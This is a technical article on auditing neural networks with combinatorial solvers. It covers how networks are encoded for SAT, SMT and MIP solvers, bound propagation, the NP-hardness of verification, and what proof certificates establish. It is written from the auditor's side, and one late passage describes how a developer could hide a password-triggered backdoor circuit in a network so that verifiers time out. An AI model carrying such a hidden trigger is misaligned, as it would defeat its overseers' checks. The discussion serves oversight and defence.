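# Using combinatorial solvers and their proof certificates to audit neural networks

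## What a solver is asked about a neural network, and what it returns

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science concerned with proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Much of the work relies on combinatorial solvers, general-purpose programs that take a list of conditions and either find a case that meets all of them or establish that none exists, even when there are far too many cases to check one at a time. Some solvers can also write a proof of their answer, called a certificate, for a second and much smaller program to check. Someone judging an AI system that others built, such as an outside auditor or a regulator, could use a certificate to accept a claim about the system without relying on the developer's word or software.

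### The network

A feed-forward neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most important such function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active if its total is positive and inactive if it is negative. The last layer produces the outputs without applying a ReLU. A classifier has one output per label and chooses the label with the highest output. Verification begins after training has set the weights, which then stay fixed.

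*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses an example network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. For the input (1, 0), the two neurons compute totals of 5 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. A network with millions of neurons works the same way but takes more steps. Networks are hard to reason about because each ReLU can be either active or inactive. Once someone fixes which neurons are active, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to analyze, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

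### From a rule to a search for a counterexample

A property is a precise condition that the network's outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated set. For the small network above, Marzari and colleagues use the property that the output is at least 0 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input (1, 0) produces an output of −5, which violates the property, so this input is called a counterexample.

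The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analyzed an early prototype made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five measurements of the positions and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, and returns one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote the properties to be checked themselves. One of them, as paraphrased in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

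Few networks come with such precise rules. Nobody can write down in numbers what makes an image a picture of a bus, so researchers use a weaker requirement called local robustness, which says that no small change to an image the network labels correctly may alter the label. For an image x₀ with correct label c and a tolerance ε, every image x that differs from x₀ by at most ε at each pixel must also get the label c. Cordeiro and colleagues trace the interest in this property to a paper by Szegedy and others, who showed that even the most accurate networks can change their classification after alterations that a person would not notice. The property covers only the surroundings of a single image, and it depends on a human having labeled that image correctly.

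No program can run a network on every input in such a set. To check that every input gives an acceptable output, verifiers, the tools that answer these questions, search the set for a counterexample, an input that gives an unacceptable output. The network, the set of inputs and the property being checked together make up a query. The verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists, which means the property fails, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none exists, which means the property holds.

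### What each kind of solver accepts

A SAT solver accepts only formulas over variables that are either true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins some variables or their negations with "or", and the solver decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Ordinary networks calculate with decimal fractions, and translating that arithmetic into true/false logic is computationally demanding, according to *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). Binarized neural networks suit a SAT solver better because their neuron values are single bits. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) showed how to write such a network as a true/false formula without approximation, so whatever the solver establishes about the formula holds for the network.

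A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver with a procedure for another kind of constraint. For neural networks this is usually linear arithmetic, meaning equations and inequalities between weighted sums. The SAT solver picks a case, such as which ReLUs are active, and the arithmetic procedure checks whether any numbers satisfy the constraints in that case. Reluplex, a solver built by Katz and colleagues, extends a standard procedure for linear arithmetic to handle ReLUs directly and splits into cases only when it has to.

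Mixed-integer programming (MIP) is optimization under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is active. A MIP solver can find an optimum as well as answer yes or no. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used one in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* to find the smallest change to an image that alters the label the network gives it.

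Many verifiers no longer hand the whole query to a general solver, though the queries and the possible answers stay the same. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best performers in that year's edition of the field's yearly competition combine two specialized methods. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. Branch and bound splits a query into cases and discards each case that the bounds already settle.

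### What an exhaustive answer adds to testing

Developers usually check a network by running it on samples or, more aggressively, by attacking it with a program that changes an input in small steps, each in whatever direction makes an error more likely. If the attack finds an error, that proves the network can fail, but if it finds none, developers can't tell whether no error exists or the attack was too weak.

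Tjeng and colleagues compared a strong attack with a solver on classifiers of handwritten digits. They let each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to 0.1. For one network, the attack produced a wrong label on 4.11% of the test images, including images the network mislabels without any changes to the pixels. The solver settled every image and put the true figure at 4.38%, close to the attack's result. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 0.4, the attack reached 39.22% but the true figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed about one failing image in five.

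A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Many sound tools are incomplete and have a third output, "unknown". They replace the exact set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set. The property holds if this larger set contains no bad outputs. Otherwise, the tool cannot determine whether the network can produce any of them. This approach can lose a lot of precision. On the small digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues examined, the best incomplete method could guarantee less than half of the networks' actual tolerance.

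A complete solver is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. Ladner and colleagues give figures for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on 10,000 small color photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of the networks labeled 83.54% of the photographs correctly. The tool proved local robustness, for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, on 66.04% of the photographs and ran out of time on 6.58%. An auditor should want to see the timeout rate reported separately, because a timeout doesn't show whether the network is robust on that image.

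### Why the two answers deserve different trust

When a verifier returns SAT, it includes a counterexample, which anyone who has the network can check by running the network on it. An UNSAT result, meaning that no counterexample exists, comes with nothing similar to check, so a false one looks the same as a true one. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) starts from this asymmetry.

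VNN-COMP's rules reflect the asymmetry. For most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it. The organizers run its counterexample through a fixed version of a standard program for executing networks. Ladner and colleagues admit that this check is imperfect. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round, so an input almost exactly on the boundary may violate the property in one program and satisfy it in another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose outputs meet the conditions only within a margin of 0.0001 still earns its tool full points, but the organizers do not penalize a tool that answered UNSAT.

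An UNSAT answer can come with a certificate, a written proof that a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects. A toy network from Isac and colleagues shows how a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Its first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its second takes the ReLU of −2 times the first, and the output equals the second. The question is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The first neuron is never negative, so the input to the second neuron's ReLU is never positive, and the output is always 0. This proves that the answer is UNSAT without running the network.

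SAT solvers routinely produce such proofs. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), a paper in pure mathematics, describes the certificate as a log of the solver's deductions, which a separate program verifies step by step. So far, only a handful of neural network verifiers support proof production, according to Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) in *Picid*. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for UNSAT results as a longer-term goal of the competition.

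Even with a certificate, an auditor must trust the checker, the translation of the network into constraints, and the wording of the property. These are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee the result. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three checkers and five solvers.

### Whether a bad input exists, and how many there are

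When a solver searches for a counterexample in a neural network, one should often expect it to find one. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, point out that training is a random process and that designers tend to claim only that a system behaves well with high probability. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), a survey, treats a few counterexamples as acceptable in a neural network, though not in conventional software. On this view, an auditor who learns only that some bad input exists has learned very little. The auditor also can't use that result to rank two networks that both fail.

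Model counting computes, exactly or approximately, how many assignments satisfy a formula, so it can show how common violations are. For the small network of Marzari and colleagues, the yes/no query returns SAT, as it would if there were only one violation. To count the violations, Marzari and colleagues divide the range of each input into steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, a violation rate of 87.7%.

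Counting the inputs that satisfy a property is harder than deciding whether one exists, so tools often return an estimate with a guarantee. The tool that Baluta and colleagues built for binarized networks returns a number within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen level of confidence. They intend it for questions close to an auditor's, such as how many small changes to an image produce a wrong label, how many inputs a hidden trigger pattern works on if an attacker has trained the network to react to it, and how often a recommended salary changes when only the applicant's gender does.

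Dividing the number of violations by the size of the input set gives the probability of a violation only if every input is equally likely. In practice they aren't, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a stated probability distribution over the inputs and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe, though the choice of distribution then has to be justified. Even if violations are rare, an adversary who chooses the input needs only one. The count is therefore mostly useful to auditors worried about accidents, while those worried about attackers still need to know whether any violation exists.

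The usefulness of these methods to people who oversee AI depends first on how large a network they can handle. The networks at VNN-COMP 2026 had up to 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training), but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes anything beyond a few million neurons as a challenge. Usefulness also depends on how far someone can trust an answer, especially UNSAT, when the tool that produced it may contain errors. Finally, it depends on what an overseer gains from a proven property or a reliable count, given that somebody first had to choose the property and the set of inputs.

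## Theory: turning networks into solver problems, and the worst-case cost

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers reason and where they lose precision. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

The property is that f never reaches 0.6. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), so that f = p − 2q. A person can check the property by drawing the graph of f, which stays at 0 until x = 0, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The property holds, so the right answer to the query is UNSAT. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to reach the answer from the formula.

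### Three upper bounds for one output

The method that needs the least computation tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and ignores how the quantities depend on each other. Since x lies between −1 and 1, p lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, q lies between 0 and 0.5. These intervals allow p − 2q to be as large as 1, which is above 0.6, so the method can't settle the query. The bound is too loose because it combines p = 1, which needs x = 1, with q = 0, which needs x ≤ 0.5.

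A better method keeps some of the dependence on x. Suppose a neuron's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of y = ReLU(z) is a bent line, flat from z = l to z = 0 and then rising to the point (u, u). The triangle relaxation replaces this line with the triangle whose corners are the line's two ends and its bend. Three inequalities describe the triangle: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For p, the third is p ≤ (x + 1)/2.

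All the constraints are now linear, so maximizing p − 2q is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The maximum is at x = 0.5, where the triangle allows p = 0.75 and q = 0. The upper bound is therefore 0.75, which is still too high. The real network has p = 0.5 at that input.

To do better, the verifier splits the first ReLU into its two cases. If x ≤ 0, then p = 0 and f = −2q, which is at most 0. If x ≥ 0, then p = x and f = x − 2q. Because q ≥ 0, f is at most x, and because q ≥ x − 0.5, f is also at most 1 − x. The smaller of x and 1 − x never exceeds 0.5, so neither does f. The true maximum is 0.5, and the verifier finds it without splitting the second ReLU.

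| Method | Upper bound on f | Proves that f stays below 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | No |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.75 | No |
| Triangle relaxation, first ReLU split | 0.5 | Yes |

The interval method still fails after splitting. When both neurons are active, x lies between 0.5 and 1, but the intervals allow p = 1 together with q = 0.

### The query for an SMT solver

An SMT solver receives the query as a list of conditions on x, p and q:

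- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- either x ≤ 0 and p = 0, or x ≥ 0 and p = x
- either x ≤ 0.5 and q = 0, or x ≥ 0.5 and q = x − 0.5
- p − 2q ≥ 0.6

The last condition is the opposite of the property, because the solver looks for a counterexample. Each "either … or" stands for one ReLU, and all four combinations of cases fail:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | What the conditions require | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
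| inactive | inactive | 0 ≥ 0.6 | false |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 | no such x |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0.5 | no such x |
| active | active | 1 − x ≥ 0.6 and x ≥ 0.5 | the first needs x ≤ 0.4 |

With n neurons the table has 2ⁿ rows. Katz and colleagues report that general SMT solvers run into this growth in practice, which limits the plain encoding to very small networks. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the total going in and one for the value coming out, and lets the two be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on every variable as it runs, which can show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter limits had settled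 which case applied to each of the others.

### The query for a MIP solver

A MIP solver doesn't accept "either … or", so the encoding uses a switch s that must be 0 or 1. Tjeng and colleagues describe a ReLU whose total z lies between l and u with four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·s
- y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds because y = 0 and z ≥ l. If s = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly, provided l and u are correct limits.

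In the example, the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, which gives p ≤ s and p ≤ x + 1 − s. The second has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and has its own switch. To maximize p − 2q, the solver first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four inequalities back into the triangle. The best solution is then x = 0.5, p = 0.75 and s = 0.75, which would make the first neuron three quarters active. A real neuron is either active or inactive, so the solver tries s = 0 and s = 1 separately and finds that the maximum is 0.5.

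Tighter limits l and u leave the solver less work. Suppose the only known limits on the first neuron's total were −10 and 10. The encoding would still be exact, because those limits are valid, but the relaxed problem would allow p = 5.25 at x = 0.5, raising the first upper bound from 0.75 to 5.25. In a large network, this looseness adds up from layer to layer. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced a digit classifier's separate limits l and u with a single symmetric limit, the average number of cases the solver explored per image rose from about 2 to 1,279, and the solving time rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

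Good limits can also make a neuron's 0/1 variable unnecessary. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable. Their verifier first computes rough limits with intervals, then solves the slower linear programs only for neurons not yet shown to be stable.

The triangle is the tightest relaxation that uses only l and u, the limits on z. Even with the best l and u, it ignores the separate limits on the inputs whose weighted sum is z. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the tightest relaxation that also uses these input limits. It needs exponentially many inequalities, so the method adds only those that the current relaxed solution violates, and it can find a violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. This made a leading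 MIP solver seven times faster on smaller verification problems. It doesn't help in the two-neuron example, because each neuron there has only one input.

### Binarized neurons as clauses

A binarized neuron adds up bits, with weights of 1 or −1 and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. A SAT solver has no addition, but the rule amounts to counting. Subtracting a bit is the same as adding its negation and subtracting 1, so every such neuron becomes a statement of the form "the output is true exactly when at least k of these literals are true", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Logicians call this a cardinality constraint. Yang, Tan and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, use the example

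x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 if and only if x₄,

which is a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and the constant −1.

Six clauses express the same thing. If x₄ is true, at most one of the three literals can be false, so every pair must contain a true one:

- ¬x₄ or x₁ or ¬x₂
- ¬x₄ or x₁ or x₃
- ¬x₄ or ¬x₂ or x₃

If any two of the literals are true, x₄ must be true as well:

- x₄ or ¬x₁ or x₂
- x₄ or ¬x₁ or ¬x₃
- x₄ or x₂ or ¬x₃

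Listing every combination works for three inputs, but a hundred inputs with k = 50 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. Practical translations therefore add helper variables that keep a running count, so the number of variables and clauses grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that a network of a few hundred neurons can still produce millions of each.

Jia and Rinard instead built a SAT solver that stores each neuron as one cardinality constraint and tracks how many of its literals are true or false so far. In the example, if x₄ is true and x₁ is false, the solver immediately infers that ¬x₂ and x₃ are both true. Robustness can be expressed the same way, because "at most ε input bits differ from the original" is also a cardinality constraint.

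### Learning from failed cases

Modern SAT solvers owe much of their speed to clause learning. Whenever a series of guesses ends in a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and records a new clause that forbids that combination everywhere. In an SMT solver the contradictions can also come from the arithmetic procedure. Let A mean "the first neuron is active" and B mean "the second neuron is active". The example then goes as follows:

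1. The SAT solver guesses that A is false. The arithmetic procedure gets p = 0 and q ≥ 0, so p − 2q can't reach 0.6. Nothing in this argument depends on B, so the solver learns the clause "A". It has eliminated two rows of the table at once.
2. A must now be true, which gives p = x. The solver guesses that B is false. Then q = 0 and x ≤ 0.5, yet f = x would have to be at least 0.6. The solver learns "not A, or B".
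3. The two clauses force B to be true. Then f = 1 − x and x ≥ 0.5, and again f can't reach 0.6. The solver learns "not A, or not B".
4. No choice of A and B satisfies all three clauses, so the answer is UNSAT.

An arithmetic procedure that also uses the triangle for undecided neurons finishes sooner, because after step 1 it establishes that f is at most 0.5 whatever B is.

A clause that lists fewer guesses rules out more cases, so the solver gains most from short clauses. Isac and colleagues derive their clauses from the proof that a case is impossible. That proof is a set of weights, the Farkas multipliers, which add the inequalities up to a contradiction. A guess whose inequalities have weight zero did not contribute to the contradiction, so the clause can omit it. Reluplex used a simpler form of the idea. Katz and colleagues describe a search eight splits deep that hits a contradiction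 that split 5 had already caused, so the solver can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 immediately without trying their other cases.

According to Isac and colleagues, most current neural network verifiers lack this design and instead either mix the case logic with the arithmetic or separate the two so much that little information passes between them.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Solving a linear program for every case gets expensive in a large network. Bound propagation replaces it with a calculation about as simple as running the network. For an upper bound on f = p − 2q, the method needs a line above p and a line below q. The triangle supplies the line above, p ≤ (x + 1)/2. Below q there is a choice, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every slope α between 0 and 1. Putting both lines in gives

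f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

This leaves a single linear formula in x, whose maximum lies at one end of the input range. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is 3, which is worse. With α = 0.25 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75, the same as the linear program's. In a deeper network, the method works backward from the output, replacing each layer of neurons with such lines until only the inputs are left.

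The "α" in the name of the competition winner α,β-CROWN refers to this tuning. According to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it improves the bounds for the inner layers and the output together by following gradients, much as training adjusts weights. The computation runs on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

If the bound is still too weak, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and computes new bounds for each of its two cases. In the example, the inactive case gives f ≤ 0. In the active case, p is exactly x, and α = 0.5 gives f ≤ 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the verifier discards both cases and returns UNSAT. If one case had stayed open, the verifier would have split it again. The process must end because a linear program settles any case in which every ReLU is fixed.

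A split also adds information, such as x ≤ 0, which the "β" part of the tool uses when computing bounds. The tool adds inequalities that rule out impossible combinations, an idea borrowed from MIP. For smaller networks, it passes the query to a MIP solver, using the limits from bound propagation as l and u.

### Why no method can always be fast

All these methods can examine exponentially many cases, and complexity theory suggests this is unavoidable. A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe no fast method for NP-complete problems exists, though nobody has proved it. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, so "yes" means SAT.

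In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

One half of an NP-completeness proof is showing that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the witness, since anyone can run the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and the proof did not rule out that every counterexample was too long to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Given this list, finding a counterexample is a linear program. In the two-neuron example, the list would be two bits long.

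The extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also closes the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of limited length, so if any counterexample exists, a short one does too.

The other half shows hardness by disguising a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether some assignment satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. Small groups of neurons play the part of the logic. "Not x" is 1 − x, and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is

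1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which equals 1 if at least one of the bits is 1 and equals 0 otherwise. The output adds up the results for all the clauses. It equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies every one of them, so a solver that can tell whether the output reaches that number has solved the puzzle.

The difficulty is that a network accepts any number between 0 and 1, not only the two ends. Katz and colleagues added a check that was supposed to admit only values close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it admits everything in between as well. The damage is easy to see for an input with ½ in every position. Each "or" then receives 1.5 in total and outputs 1, whatever the formula says, so the network appears to satisfy even puzzles with no solution. The repaired check computes

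ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile mended this half in their own way in a later version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows hardness for networks with one hidden layer when the property is a single threshold on the output, as in the example with 0.6. This result holds for any set of inputs that has some volume.

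Having few inputs helps, but only up to a point. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear. The example has three, since the fourth combination (inactive, then active) never occurs. With d inputs, L hidden layers and at most n neurons in each, the number of regions is at most on the order of n^(dL), and a program could check them all. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that essentially no algorithm is faster than this in the worst case, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. The proof turns a known hard problem, finding a group of mutually connected points in a graph, into a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the size of the group.

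Froese and colleagues also proved that approximating a network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Bound propagation runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, for any constant factor there are networks on which its upper bound exceeds the true maximum by more than that factor.

All of this assumes that the verifier knows the weights exactly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers weights known only to within a small tolerance. For a network with no ReLUs, verification with exact weights is a linear program. With uncertain weights, even when the tolerance is very small, it becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which researchers believe is harder than any problem in NP. An unknown weight in one layer multiplies an unknown weight in the next, so the constraints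 are no longer linear.

### Counting is harder still

The repaired 3SAT construction also shows that counting counterexamples is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the witnesses for any problem in NP. Its check forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1, so each satisfying assignment of the formula corresponds to exactly one counterexample, and counting one counts the other. The argument carries over to binarized networks in which a neuron may read only some of the inputs, because a clause is a cardinality constraint with k = 1. It doesn't show that computing the volume of the set of counterexamples in an ordinary network is hard, because the construction produces only finitely many counterexamples, and a finite set of points has zero volume.

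When every clause has only two literals, a program can quickly tell whether a satisfying assignment exists, but counting the satisfying assignments is still #P-hard. A decision solver can stop at the first counterexample, and it can discard a case as soon as the bounds rule out any violation. A counting solver must also work out how many violations there are in the cases that contain them.

### Transformers and texts of any length

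The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, accepts text of any length. Its attention layers let each position draw information from other positions, which are chosen by a score. The natural question is whether some text, of any length, makes the transformer produce a given output.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified transformer in which each position reads only the other position with the highest score. They proved that the query is EXPSPACE-complete, so solving it can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This is far worse than NP under the usual assumptions.

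The proof relies on a small transformer being able to check a very long count. The text it checks is a row of numbered entries, such as 0000 followed by a symbol, then 0001 and another symbol, and so on up to 1111. The transformer uses attention to retrieve the previous entry's number and checks that the current one is larger by one. With N bits per number, a transformer whose size grows only moderately with N can check a row of 2ᴺ entries, and then further rows in the same way. It can also use attention to find the most recent entry with the same number, which lets it compare each entry with the one directly above it. It can therefore check every step of a program that uses exponentially much memory.

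The shortest text that produces the given output can be at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols long, which for N = 10 is a number with 309 digits. An auditor of a ReLU network can count on a SAT answer coming with a counterexample short enough to check, but this can fail for transformers that accept texts of unlimited length.

For some other variants, the query is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Sälzer and others showing this for transformers with standard softmax attention, which blends information from all positions. The result applies when the numbers inside the transformer may have any finite number of digits and the model has no separate encoding of positions. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves the same for the general form of state space models,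 a rival design that reads a text step by step. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) notes that hardness results for the encoder, the part that reads a text, carry over to models that add a decoder to write one.

Real systems limit both the length of the text and the precision of the numbers. Under these limits the query is in NP again, because anyone can check a proposed text by running it through the model. It is therefore answerable in principle, but there are far too many possible texts to try them all. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that transformers remain largely out of reach for verification tools. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't hold large counters, because their proof depends on such counters.

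### What the worst case says about trained networks

Hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. Trained networks can be much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues examined a digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, of which only about 312 on average were unstable when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. A smaller network had about 121 unstable ReLUs per image, which allow more than 10³⁶ combinations of on and off states, but the solver explored an average of two cases. For at least half of the images it explored none, because the first relaxed problem already gave the answer.

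The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked show the same gap. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, a number with 91 digits. For one of the properties about an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network.

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks of identical design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, that differed only in how their developers trained them to resist attacks. One had about 121 unstable ReLUs per image and the other about 546, and verifying the second took almost 40 times as long. Developers can thus train a network to be easier for others to verify.

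The difficulty of a query depends on the set of inputs as well as the network. Few ReLUs change state in a small neighborhood around one image, but many do when the inputs range widely, which brings the query closer to the worst case. Katz and colleagues' solver timed out on an aircraft property with a large set of inputs. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network and so twice as many ReLUs, but they succeeded only for small networks. This is a problem for auditors, because properties that cover a broad set of inputs are usually the ones worth knowing.

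The worst case also matters when a developer has something to hide. The neurons for "not" and "or" can be combined to imitate any logic circuit, including one that checks a secret password against a scrambled copy. A developer could build such a circuit into a network so that it misbehaves only when the input contains the password. To find that input, a solver would have to unscramble the password, which good cryptography is designed to prevent. The solver would most likely time out, so an auditor who suspects the developer has reason to treat a timeout as a possible warning sign.

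## Theory: what a certificate contains and what checking it establishes

A solver that returns UNSAT has found reasons to discard every case. A certificate records those reasons so that a simpler program can check them without repeating the search. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that researchers certify each answer separately because modern solvers are too large and complicated to prove correct.

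### Proofs made of clauses

The clauses that a SAT solver learns form most of a proof. Each one follows from the original formula and the clauses learned before it. If the solver learns the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true, the formula has no solution. The checker only needs a quick way to confirm that each clause follows.

The checker tests each new clause by unit propagation. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true, which may in turn force a literal in another clause. The checker assumes that all the new clause's literals are false and propagates. If this makes every literal in an existing clause false, the assumption was impossible, so the new clause holds. The clauses that modern SAT solvers learn pass this test by construction, according to *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024).

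Philipp gives an example with four clauses that no assignment satisfies:

1. a or b
2. a or ¬b
3. ¬a or b
4. ¬a or ¬b

The proof adds two more:

5. a. (If a is false, clause 1 forces b to be true, and clause 2 is then false.)
6. The empty clause. (Clause 5 forces a, clause 3 forces b, and clause 4 is then false.)

A certificate in the DRAT format contains only the new clauses, so the checker must work out which earlier clauses to propagate. The LRAT format, from *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), lists them as hints, "1, 2" for the first step and "5, 3, 4" for the second. The checker looks up those clauses in that order instead of searching, so it can be small enough for people to prove it correct. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that, with one leading solver, checking LRAT proofs now takes less time than solving.

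Both formats also allow steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses. Such a step may rule out some solutions, as long as it leaves at least one if there were any. A solver can use this to introduce a new variable as shorthand for a combination of old ones. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) explains that several techniques in leading solvers can't be expressed with resolution, the older rule that combines "a or b" and "¬a or c" into "b or c". Because these extra steps can change the number of solutions, certificates for counts can't use them freely.

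### Proofs made of inequalities

Binarized neurons count, which is awkward to express in clauses, so a pseudo-Boolean proof uses inequalities over bits instead. It may add inequalities, multiply them by whole numbers, or divide them and round up. For example, adding a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1 gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5, which rounds up to 2 because a sum of bits is a whole number. A proof of UNSAT ends in an impossible inequality such as 0 ≥ 1. Szeider (2026) notes in *PBLean* that these rules give short proofs that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes, while resolution proofs grow exponentially with n. In VeriPB, the format Szeider works with, solvers can write high-level steps, and a separate tool expands them into eight simple types of rule before the final check.

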